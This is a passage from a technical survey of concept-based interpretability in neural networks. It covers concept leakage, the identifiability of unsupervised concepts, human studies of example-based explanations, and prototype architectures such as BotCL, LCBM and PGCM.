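More labels for 4s and 5s do not solve the problem, because when a labelled factor is statistically related to an unlabelled one, a concept that matches the labelled factor more closely also reveals more about the unlabelled one. GlanceNets instead try to detect images unlike the training data. They reject an image if its reconstruction error is too high or its code is too far from every class prototype, with thresholds set to include 95% of the training examples. In the test, the network rejected about 85% of the images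 and gave each a random label. This reduced leakage from about 30%, slightly higher than for the concept bottleneck model, to about 2%.

In another test, the training images showed shapes of different kinds, sizes and angles, but always in nearly the same position. The models then had to classify new images by position, which none of the labelled concepts described. Leakage was 80% for the concept bottleneck model, 98% for a GlanceNet without rejection, and negligible for a GlanceNet with rejection.

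GlanceNets thus prevent leakage from affecting predictions mainly by rejecting unfamiliar images. The results without rejection show that the concepts still contain the extra information. Rejection is a sensible precaution if unfamiliar inputs are rare, but a network that rejects 85% of a new hospital's scans would be of little use there. The method also does not protect against leakage when familiar-looking images contain something the labels left out.

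Leakage is harder to define for a concept learned without labels, because the concept has no intended meaning. A developer can only compare it with the name someone gave it later. If people call a concept "stripes" after seeing its top examples, but its value also depends on redness, either the concept leaks or the name is wrong.

### Assumptions in place of labels

In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) ask which assumptions would let unlabelled data determine the concepts. They focus mainly on concepts extracted from a trained network's activations. Their models combine a probability distribution over the concepts with a mixing function that turns concepts into activations, possibly with noise.

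Suppose we replace the concepts with a one-to-one function of them, such as a rotation. We cannot detect this replacement from the data if the assumptions allow the new concepts' distribution and an allowed mixing function can produce the same activations from the new concepts. Squires and Ravikumar prove that if only harmless replacements, such as reordering the concepts, meet both conditions, then the data determine the concepts apart from those replacements. The proof requires the allowed concept distributions to cover the same full range of values, and mixing to be continuous and one-to-one, apart from noise of a suitable form.

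This turns several older theorems into applications of one rule:

| Assumptions | Replacements that can remain |
|---|---|
| Independent concepts, any one-to-one mixing | Many, including complicated nonlinear ones |
| Independent concepts with variance 1, linear mixing | Rotations and reflections |
| The same, but at most one concept is Gaussian | Changes of order and sign |
| At most s concepts active at once, linear mixing with sufficiently distinct directions | Changes of order and scale |

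The first row is the case covered by the impossibility theorem. In the second, the concepts' axes can't be determined because the concepts are Gaussian, and rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged. A standard Gaussian is therefore a poor target for a β-VAE meant to find particular axes. The third row is a 1994 theorem by Pierre Comon. Squires and Ravikumar list only changes of order there, but each concept's sign is also undetermined, because multiplying a concept by −1 preserves its variance and independence.

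In the last row, on sparse autoencoders, "sufficiently distinct" means that the *spark* of the concept directions is greater than 2s. The spark is the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning at least one is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose a layer has two channels and three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No two directions are parallel, but the third is the sum of the other two, so the spark is 3. If only one concept is active at a time, s = 1 and the condition holds because 3 > 2. All activations then lie on three lines, so a plot of the data shows the three directions. If two concepts can be active at once, s = 2 and the condition fails because 3 < 4. The points can then fill the plane instead of lying on three lines.

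Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce this condition, so the guarantee does not cover them, although Squires and Ravikumar describe checks that a developer can make after training. The missing guarantee may be one reason why two training runs on the same data often produce different concepts. Another possible reason is that training can stop at different imperfect solutions even when the best solution is unique.

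The theorems also cover only an ideal case, in which the exact distribution of activations is known, as if the data were unlimited, and the real concepts satisfy the assumptions. Squires and Ravikumar leave open what happens when the concepts violate the assumptions, for example if 12 concepts are sometimes active when the model allows only 10. They also leave to future work how to include weak supervision, such as a few concept labels, which might allow less restrictive assumptions.

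Even when the data determine a concept up to scale, its top examples can mislead, because the scale factor may be negative, which swaps the highest and lowest activations. A slant concept's top examples could then be right-slanting digits in one run and left-slanting digits in the next, even though the concept is the same. Restricting activations to non-negative values, as many sparse autoencoders do, removes this ambiguity.

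## Experiments on whether people can read a concept from examples (from 2020)

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola read Concept 3 of their 2018 digit network as diagonal strokes, while the student paper *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* describes it as a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke. A third reader, discussing the 2018 paper online, suggested "sevenness". All three appear to be describing the same figure, because the student paper presents it as the original explanation and the third reader was commenting on the 2018 paper's own prototypes. Differences between training runs therefore don't explain the disagreement.

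The three readings lead to different predictions for new images:

| New image | "Diagonal strokes" | "Dash with a diagonal" | "Sevenness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slanting 1 without a dash | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A 2 written like a Z | Active | Active | Inactive |
| A 7 with an upright stem | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Running such images through the encoder would show which reading is best. Researchers can test people's understanding in a similar way, by showing them examples and asking them to predict how a unit will respond to a new image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation as

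P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

It also recommends measuring whether readers agree, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested units in the inner layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier published in 2015. Each unit was one channel of a layer, averaged over the image. In each trial, participants saw nine images with very high activations for a unit and nine with very low ones. These examples were either real photographs or synthetic images generated by optimisation. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly.

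Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without examples, they did little better than chance (50%). With photographs they were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Experts on neural networks did no better than laypeople.

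By the formula above, the photographs had a usefulness of about 0.4, which is high. The result also favours top examples over generated prototypes, at least for predicting responses to real photographs. But people chose between two photographs from opposite ends of the unit's range, because Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve. That choice does not require a precise understanding of the unit. For example, someone with any of the three readings of Concept 3 would pick a 7 over a 0.

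The experiments also varied the number of examples. With a single highly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. Showing nine images instead of one tended to help, and so did adding images with low activations, especially when the examples were photographs. Three participants said the low-activation images were important to their decisions. This supports the students' complaint that showing only the highest activations is arbitrary.

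### Predicting the effect of a change

People may recognise the kind of picture that activates a unit without knowing which part of it matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on the same network. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. One copy had the square where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where the reduction was smallest. Participants saw nine examples for the unit and had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

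Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition. The table also includes two simple rules that use no examples:

| Condition or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 60% |
| Photographs, synthetic images or other kinds of example | 66–68% |
| Choose the copy that leaves the main object more visible | 63% |
| Choose the copy with the plainer area covered | 63% |

The examples raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points, and by about four compared with the simple rules. Careless answers are unlikely to explain the small gains, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher. Participants agreed only moderately in their choices, with kappa values of at most 0.40.

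In one condition, the examples were photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. These were no more helpful than ordinary photographs. This is discouraging for prototype networks such as ProtoPNet, which put a box around the relevant part of a training image, because people shown the box may still not know what to look for in a new image.

The test is limited because a square of fixed size may cover only part of the feature that activates a unit. People also tended to do better when the effects of the two positions differed more. Still, the examples gave people little of this kind of understanding, which a user needs to know why a network responded to an image.

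### Newer networks and less extreme images

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks have units that are easier to understand, as they might if they have room to give each feature its own unit. It compared nine networks, from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 network with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and repeated the 2020 task with more than 1,900 crowd workers. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

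With photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the larger and more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. All nine networks date from 2022 or earlier, and the experiment tested ordinary units rather than concepts from an autoencoder.

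The researchers then ran a harder version of the task with two of the networks. They kept the same examples but took the new photographs from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. The units people found easiest in the original task were not reliably easy in this one.

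The drop could mean that top examples give the wrong impression of a unit. But the two photographs in each trial also had more similar activations, which makes the choice harder however good the explanation is. The drop could also occur because moderate activations have no clear meaning. Goldberg and colleagues found that including activations outside the top 5–10% made it harder to detect labelled concepts.

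Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder photographs should reflect the same behaviour as the examples, because each unit's activations form a smooth distribution with a single peak. But a unit that responds strongly to zebras and a little less to striped shirts can also produce such a distribution, so the argument isn't conclusive.

To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the harder photographs but show participants examples from the 99th, 95th, 85th and 50th percentiles as well as the top. If accuracy recovered, the original examples were the problem. If it did not, the unit may have no readable meaning at those levels, or the two photographs may be too close in activation.

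Such examples would also be useful in ordinary explanations. If zebras have an activation of 0.9 and striped shirts 0.5, a user would also see the shirts and be less likely to name the concept "zebra". But people would have to study more images for each concept, and some from the middle of the range might have nothing obvious in common.

### The same neuron in a different dataset

Even a full range of examples shows only what a particular dataset contains. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) demonstrates this using BERT, a language model from 2018. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron often had a clear theme within one dataset but a different theme in another. Depending on the dataset, neuron 221 seemed to respond to song titles, historical events, or perhaps just sentences beginning with a date.

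According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), people who labelled each neuron's top sentences found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. The sentences from each dataset formed their own cluster in BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Each dataset therefore covers only a small part of the space, and its top sentences may have little in common with those from another dataset.

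The four-pixel autoencoder shows how this can happen. One of its mixed concepts was

u₁ = 0.6 × top brightness + 0.8 × bottom brightness

Suppose that every image in one dataset has a white top row and only the bottom row varies. The highest-ranked examples will have the brightest bottom rows, so people will call the concept "bottom brightness". If every image in a second dataset has a black bottom row, the highest-ranked examples will have the brightest top rows, and people will call the same concept "top brightness". Each name covers only half of the concept, even though the examples in each group are consistent.

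A set of top examples with an obvious theme is therefore weak evidence that the theme describes the concept. The paper recommends using several datasets. For Concept 3, handwritten letters would be worth adding to the digits, because a Z or a slanting I shares strokes with a 7 but isn't one. If a network will only ever process one kind of data, a description based on that data may be good enough. But the description could fail when the data change, which is when people may most want to check the network.

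### Showing the exceptions

Typical examples also hide unusual ones within the same dataset. In 2016, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed showing people "criticisms" as well as prototypes. A criticism is a real example that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, first chooses prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the data. It then looks for examples where the two distributions still differ, using what statisticians call a witness function:

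w(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, pⱼ)

Here k measures how similar two examples are, x₁ to xₙ are the data, and p₁ to pₘ are the prototypes. The first part is the average similarity of x to the data, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. The criticisms are examples where w(x) is far from zero, and the selection includes an extra term to keep them varied.

Suppose there are ten pictures of planes: six in the sky, three on a runway and one against a white background. Let k be 1 for pictures with the same background and 0 otherwise. If two of the three prototypes show the sky and one shows a runway, the values are:

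- Sky: 6/10 − 2/3 = −0.07
- Runway: 3/10 − 1/3 = −0.03
- White background: 1/10 − 0 = 0.10

The method would choose the plane on the white background as a criticism. Real data can give a similar result, as in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), where the criticisms for planes in CIFAR-10 had white backgrounds or unusual shapes and the prototypes were mostly passenger planes in the sky. Users can see from this what the dataset lacks, but they would need to test a classifier to find out whether it relies on the sky.

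Evidence is mixed on whether criticisms help people. In the pilot study for MMD-critic, as *SAMOSA* (2025) describes it, participants classified examples most accurately when they saw both prototypes and criticisms. But in a later user study in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people scored 50.6% with MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms and 53.2% with its prototypes alone. This difference could easily be due to chance if the figure of about 3.2 points beside each score is its margin of error.

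The highest score in that study, 57.1%, came from choosing images by how easily an adversarial attack changed a network's classification of them. The prototypes were images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps of the attack, and the criticisms were images that it misclassified after one step. Because this method depends on the network's behaviour as well as the data, it may be more suitable for explaining a network.

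Both studies looked at classes of images rather than learned concepts. For a learned concept, a criticism could be an image that activates it strongly but looks unlike the top examples, such as the striped shirt among the zebras. This would lengthen the explanation less than a full range of examples would, but it would not show how the concept behaves at low activations.

### Prototype explanations in use

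Unlike the experiments on single units, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a complete explanation helps people judge a prediction. It used 950 crowd workers, 50 in each of 19 studies, to compare two kinds of heatmap (GradCAM and BagNet) with two prototype networks (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree). ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one of them is present in the image. Participants judged predictions about bird species without seeing the species names.

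In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four different predictions and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. These are the results for birds, where the last column covers only images that the network had classified correctly:

| Method | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Correct one chosen from four |
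|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

ProtoPNet's explanations were somewhat informative, since people accepted correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the difference was only about three points. Participants understood how decision trees work (they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple one correctly), so they probably had trouble judging the prototypes. The researchers showed participants the network's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two, because the full tree, with up to ten steps, had overwhelmed people in a pilot study.

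Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the image. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation, but their p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are what the reported correlations (−0.25 and −0.52) would give with only ten data points, probably one for each prototype in an explanation. A test with so few points could easily miss a moderate match between people's ratings and the network's scores.

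*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. It argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that HIVE hid the similarity scores and separated the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks work. The first objection weakens the comparison of similarity ratings. The second is fair too, since a real user would see that a poor match had a low score. But if HIVE had shown the scores, participants could have chosen the prediction with the highest total without looking at the pictures, and the task would not have tested whether they could make sense of the prototypes.

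The participants still valued explanations. On average, they wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after learning how well they had done. A preference for explanations is therefore not good evidence that they help. The participants were not bird experts, though, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that experts doing real work would be a better test.

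### Language models as readers

Experiments with people are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would require more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Researchers who use language models to name a sparse autoencoder's concepts therefore often use the models to test the names too.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model describes a concept, a model uses the description to make predictions, and the accuracy of those predictions becomes the concept's score. In OpenAI's 2023 version, GPT-4 predicts the activation of each token in a text. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, the model has the easier task of predicting whether the concept is active anywhere in the text. This change and the use of open-source models together reduce the cost by a factor of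 about 150.

In one protocol from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a model rates how well each token fits a description, from 0 for no connection to 9 for the strongest possible instance. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the actual activations. Suppose the description is "words about weather" and the text is "The storm hit Leeds". If the ratings are 0, 9, 2 and 0 and the activations are 0, 3, 0 and 0, the score is 0.98.

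That is an excellent score, but "words about storms" would probably have done just as well. Only a text with a different weather word, such as "sunshine", could show which description is better. A high score therefore favors one description over another only if the texts separate them, just as choosing between the readings of Concept 3 requires a slanting 1 or an upright 7.

The paper is about structural shortcuts in the data used for such evaluations. For example, if the active token always came last, a model could find it without using the description. A sensible precaution is to repeat the test with an unrelated description and subtract that score. This is the automated equivalent of testing people without examples, which was very important in the 2021 experiment because 60% of answers were correct with no explanation.

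Some newer measures do not involve prediction. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reads the texts that activate a concept most, describes the concept and scores its interpretability. The scores are averaged over 100 concepts chosen at random from those that met minimum requirements for activation and number of texts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a concept's examples into representations of their meaning and uses these to calculate, among other things, how clear the examples' common theme is and whether they have several distinct themes.

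The researchers compared both kinds of measure with human judgments. This is a useful check, but agreement about whether examples have a clear theme doesn't show that the theme is right. The sentences that most activated BERT's neurons also had clear themes, but those themes changed with the dataset.

There are also reasons to be cautious about automated measures in general. Kim and colleagues tested three measures of how well a heatmap locates the object in an image, and found almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the predictions. Zimmermann and colleagues found that neither how rarely a unit was active nor how concentrated its activation was within an image reliably predicted how well people would understand it.

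The automated evaluations have made it practical to test far more concepts than the few hundred units in the human experiments. The finding that people struggle to predict less extreme activations still stands, because a language model's success would not show that people can do the same. Zimmermann and colleagues published their participants' responses for 767 units so that others could develop automated measures that match human performance. A new measure for image networks could be tested on those units, including on whether it predicts the drop in accuracy at the 99th percentile.

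## Prototypes and consistency built into concept training (from 2021)

SENN's loss rewards correct predictions, stable relevance scores and good reconstructions, but none of its terms depends on whether a concept's top examples have anything in common. Since 2021, researchers have added losses that encourage this consistency, or have redesigned the network to use examples when making predictions. Most of these methods still don't need concept labels.

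### An explanation trained alongside a classifier

SENN needs one large network for the concepts and another for the relevance scores. To avoid this cost, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, attach a small module to an ordinary image classifier. The classifier turns the image into features and predicts the class from them as usual. One extra layer turns the same features into concept activations, and another predicts the class from these activations alone. During training, a decoder also reconstructs the image from the concepts. The loss is

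L = L_C + αL_R + βL_F

L_C penalises the classifier's mistakes, and L_R is the squared reconstruction error. L_F, the fidelity loss, penalises differences between the classifier's prediction and the prediction from the concepts, so it rewards concepts that contain the information the classifier uses.

If the data have concept labels, a further loss term penalises activations that differ from them. The method also uses weak supervision that needs no annotators. It rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a small classifier predicts the angle from the concepts. This favours concepts that encode the layout of the image.

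These are the accuracies without any concept labels:

| Data | SENN | Classifier | Concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.50% | 91.68% | 90.86% |
| ImageNet | 58.55% | 65.09% | 59.73% |
| 50 kinds of animal | 76.41% | 81.04% | 79.29% |
| 200 bird species | 58.81% | 63.05% | 61.49% |

The paper's headline results come from the classifier, which doesn't use the concepts. The last column is a fairer comparison with SENN, and there the method's advantage on ImageNet shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 1.2. When the method trains with concept labels on birds, the classifier scores 65.28%, against 64.17% for a concept bottleneck model, but predictions from its concepts alone reach 62.59%.

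Because the classifier doesn't use the concepts, this design gives up the main advantage of a built-in explanation. This may matter little on CIFAR-10, where the two predictions agreed for 99% of images. On ImageNet they agreed for 90%, so for one image in ten the explanation supports a different class from the one the network predicted.

The best evidence about the examples comes from removing the decoder. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, but the top images for each concept had nothing obvious in common. Sarkar and colleagues conclude, judging by eye, that reconstruction produces better concepts. Even with the decoder, each CIFAR-10 concept captured features of only one class. The network had ten concepts for ten classes, so an explanation can be nearly circular, such as that a picture shows a cat because the cat concept is active. On ImageNet, 100 concepts covered 1,000 classes,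 and one of them captured the faces of tigers, cheetahs and other cats.

The rotation task made little difference. It raised the accuracy of the concepts alone by between 0.1 and 0.5 points on three data sets and lowered the classifier's accuracy by up to 1.2 points. The gain on ImageNet is unclear because the paper gives both 59.73% and 58.73% for the version without rotation. The evidence for faster training than SENN is clearer. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 6.9 seconds, compared with 11.3 for SENN and 4.2 for a concept bottleneck model.

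### Losses for agreement between examples

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, include agreement between examples in the loss. Their network, BotCL, learns a prototype for each concept and compares it with every location in the image's feature map, giving each location an attention value between 0 and 1. The concept's activation is the hyperbolic tangent of the sum of these values, which keeps it below 1. With attention values of 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0, the sum is 1.5 and the activation is 0.91.

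BotCL predicts the class from the activations alone, with one fixed weight for each pair of concept and class. Users see the top examples for each concept with the attended regions highlighted. Besides the usual classification loss, training uses these terms:

| Loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar features at the attended locations in all images where the concept is active |
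| Distinctiveness | Different average features for different concepts |
| Quantisation | Activations close to 0 or 1 |
| Contrastive | Similar sets of concepts for images of the same class, and different sets for images of different classes |
| Reconstruction (instead of the contrastive loss) | Activations from which a decoder can rebuild the image |

The contrastive loss first rescales each activation to the range −1 to 1. For a pair of images, it multiplies the matching activations, adds up the products and applies a logistic function. If both images have the activations (1, 1, −1), the sum is 3 and the logistic function gives 0.95, which serves as the predicted probability that the images belong to the same class. The loss is then 0.05 if they do and 3.05 if they don't.

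This term uses class labels but needs no concept labels. It can discourage useful concepts. For example, two species of woodpecker may share a red head, a striped back and a long beak. The loss penalises the network for giving them the same concepts, even where that would be the most natural description.

The consistency loss comes closest to what people want from a set of examples, but it measures similarity between the network's features. The attacks on ProtoPNet showed that an encoder can give a bird's head and stomach nearly the same code, so a low consistency loss doesn't guarantee that the examples look alike to a person.

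Wang and colleagues compared BotCL with SENN, ProtoPNet and an ordinary network:

| Data | Ordinary network | SENN | ProtoPNet | BotCL, reconstruction | BotCL, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Birds | 73.1% | 64.2% | 72.5% | 69.3% | 74.0% |
| ImageNet, first 200 classes | 78.6% | 67.3% | 75.2% | 72.0% | 79.5% |

The reconstruction loss did better on digits and worse on photographs. This was expected, because a 7 nearly always has its sharp corner at the top right, while the parts of a photograph can be almost anywhere. A short list of concepts that are present or absent can't record all those positions. The result supports the earlier suspicion that reconstruction was limiting SENN's performance on natural images.

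For digits, the decoder can help test what a concept means. One concept appeared to mark the lower part of a 9's vertical stroke. Setting its activation to zero changed the reconstruction from a 9 to something like a 0. This change is stronger evidence of the concept's meaning than a row of example 9s, because it shows which part of the digit corresponds to the concept.

They also asked crowd workers to describe each concept by choosing phrases from a fixed list, with "none of them" as an option. Twenty people judged each digit concept and 30 judged each bird concept. For comparison, people also judged regions that the researchers had marked by hand and regions scribbled at random:

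| Result | Marked by hand | BotCL | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: found something consistent | 100% | 82.5% | 12.2% |
| Digits: pairs of answers that matched | 83.8% | 58.1% | 16.3% |
| Birds: found something consistent | 94.9% | 87.4% | 21.2% |
| Birds: pairs of answers that matched | 59.5% | 53.0% | 19.8% |

On birds, BotCL's concepts were almost as easy to describe as hand-marked regions, which is impressive for concepts learned without labels. The fixed list probably made agreement easier, though, and people can agree on a wrong description. The study also didn't include SENN, so it doesn't measure how much BotCL improved on SENN's readability.

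It also doesn't show which loss was responsible. Varying the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness losses hardly changed accuracy on birds or ImageNet. On artificial images made of simple shapes, where the right concepts are known, BotCL classified 99.8% correctly with 15 concepts. But its concepts tended to cover several shapes at once, and they scored 0.744 for purity, compared with 0.978 for simple clustering. High accuracy and a distinctiveness loss were evidently not enough to give each shape its own concept.

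BotCL also needs the right number of concepts for each data set. Accuracy falls with too few, and training tends to fail with too many. With more than 200 classes, BotCL became less accurate than an ordinary network.

### The same concepts in photographs and drawings

A photograph of an alarm clock and a cartoon of one should share concepts such as "round face". In *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) found that existing methods often assigned different concepts to images of the same class, especially when the images came from different domains, such as photographs and cartoons. They proposed three changes to SENN.

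**Representative concept extraction** adds a network that predicts the class from the concepts alone. The final output is a weighted sum of this prediction and the usual one based on concepts and relevance scores. This favors concepts that are useful for classification even without the relevance scores, which addresses the concern that SENN's predictions depend mostly on its relevance network. It also makes the output harder to explain. Both predictions pass through small neural networks, so a user can no longer add up the products of activation and relevance score to get the result.

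**Contrastive learning** makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the model to assign similar concepts to copies of the same image and different concepts to copies of different images. Unlike BotCL's contrastive loss, it doesn't need class labels. It should discourage concepts that depend on incidental details, such as the colours of a particular drawing style.

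**Prototype-based grounding** stores one prototype per class, which is an average of concept activations:

prototype = μ × (average for the source domain) + (1 − μ) × (average for the target domain)

The source is the domain with plenty of training images, and the target has only a few. If the activations for alarm clocks average (0.8, 0.1) in photographs and (0.4, 0.5) in cartoons, a μ of 0.5 gives a prototype of (0.6, 0.3). The loss pulls the activations of every alarm clock towards this prototype. A final term rewards similar activations within a class and domain. These prototypes are averages of codes, as in few-shot learning, and users never see them. The method still explains a concept by showing its top examples.

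On Office-Home, a collection of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, the full method was more accurate than SENN in 11 of 12 combinations of source and target. Its average accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 65.6% for SENN and 66.2% for an ordinary network. The largest gain was from 52.5% to 58.7%, with artworks as the source and clip art as the target. However, nine of SENN's 12 results match the ordinary network's to a tenth of a percentage point. Separately trained networks would be very unlikely to match so often, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

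Sinha and colleagues measure concept overlap by dividing the number of concepts two images share by the total number found in either image. Images with concepts {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} share two out of four, for a score of 0.5. They average the scores over pairs of images from the same class. On two collections of object images, SENN's scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.31, depending on the target domain, and the new method's from 0.47 to 0.71. BotCL did about as well as the new method.

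A network can score high overlap without learning good concepts. If it had one concept per class, active on every image of that class and no others, it would score a perfect 1. Training could move towards this solution, because the main experiments used as many concepts as classes and the losses reward agreement within a class. The published examples suggest that it did not fully reach it, since some concepts covered more than one class. One concept's top images were objects with round faces, including alarm clocks and rotary telephones, and another's were flat screens, both televisions and monitors.

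Too much agreement also reduced accuracy. With artworks as the source and clip art as the target, accuracy was 53.3% without grounding, 58.7% with a grounding weight of 0.1 and 54.0% with a weight of 1. At the highest weight, the activations were almost identical to their class prototypes, so they probably varied too little between images.

### On/off concepts with room for detail

Representing each concept with a single number limits accuracy when there are few concepts. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) address this with the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), introduced in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. Each concept is either on or off, but it also has an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that can describe details. For example, the embedding of a vehicle concept could represent the vehicle's size and colour.

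To classify an image, LCBM performs these steps:

1. A pretrained image network extracts features, and a small network for each concept turns them into that concept's embedding cⱼ.
2. LCBM multiplies the embedding by the concept's learned prototype tⱼ, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A logistic function turns the total into the probability that the concept is on.
3. Another network computes a weight for each class from the embedding. The class's score is the sum of the weights of the concepts that are on.

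Training rewards correct predictions and accurate reconstructions from the embeddings of active concepts. It also keeps each concept's average activation across each batch near a chosen rate. At a rate of 20%, a concept can be fully on for two images in a batch of ten and off for the other eight. Applying the target to each image separately would push every probability towards 20%, leaving no concept clearly on or off.

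These are some of the accuracies with a ResNet-18:

| Data | Concepts | Ordinary network | SENN | BotCL, contrastive | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 81.5% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 20 | 59.5% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 57.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 30 | 57.6% | 38.2% | 33.6% | 57.8% |
| Birds | 112 | 68.0% | 44.8% | 51.1% | 60.5% |

LCBM was far more accurate than SENN and BotCL when there were many more classes than concepts. On birds, it was more than seven percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network, although De Santis and colleagues describe the loss as never more than 1–2%. With a larger image network, the difference on birds was only 0.6 points.

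The embeddings make the explanation less complete. A user sees that a concept is active and how much it contributed, but not which of the 128 numbers in its embedding produced that contribution. The concept "vehicle" might support "fire engine" because its embedding encodes the colour red, but the user would see only "vehicle". This resembles leakage in concept bottleneck models, although here the extra information is intentional.

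A "dictionary" shows the seven training images that most activate each concept. On Tiny ImageNet, one concept's images showed flowers and plants, another's long, thin objects, and a third's large mammals such as bison and bears. On CIFAR-10, some concepts matched a whole class, such as horses or trucks, while others grouped pictures with dark or light backgrounds. Users can see from the background concepts that the network may rely on something other than the object.

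The dictionaries can mislead viewers, as top examples often do. In one task, the network predicts the sum of two handwritten digits. The concept for 9 apparently responds to even a single 9, but the images that most activated it all contained two, so a viewer could conclude that it detects only pairs.

De Santis and colleagues tested the dictionaries on 72 people, who each answered nine questions about LCBM and nine about BotCL. Participants had to find the one image in five that didn't belong, choose an image to complete a set of four, and name a concept. With LCBM, they were up to 25% more accurate than with BotCL at finding the odd image and up to 64% more accurate at completing the set, and their names for a concept were more alike. The study did not include SENN. Its questions used only dictionary images, so they tested whether the strongest examples look alike, but not whether people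 could predict the network's response to an ordinary image.

On the five data sets with human-defined concepts, the best match between LCBM's concepts and those definitions gave F1 scores from 0.55 to 0.88, against 0.41 to 0.61 for SENN. The highest score came from a network trained only to tell even digits from odd ones. Given ten concepts, it learned roughly one for each digit. This is the most natural way to solve the task, so the result may be unusually favourable.

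### Named concepts tied to pictures

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) addresses how a user can check that a network uses named concepts as intended. A concept bottleneck model may predict "blond hair" from the background, and the concept's activation alone would not reveal this. In a Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM), every concept prediction goes through a prototype that the user can see.

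The model has five main components:

- A segmentation network cuts the image into parts. For faces, these are the skin, hair, lips and nose, each with everything else blacked out.
- The prototype selector encodes a part, compares its code with each prototype's code, and turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1.
- The image decoder draws each prototype as a picture.
- The concept decoder gives the probability of each named concept for each prototype.
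- The task predictor takes the concepts of all the parts, rounded to yes or no, and predicts the final answer.

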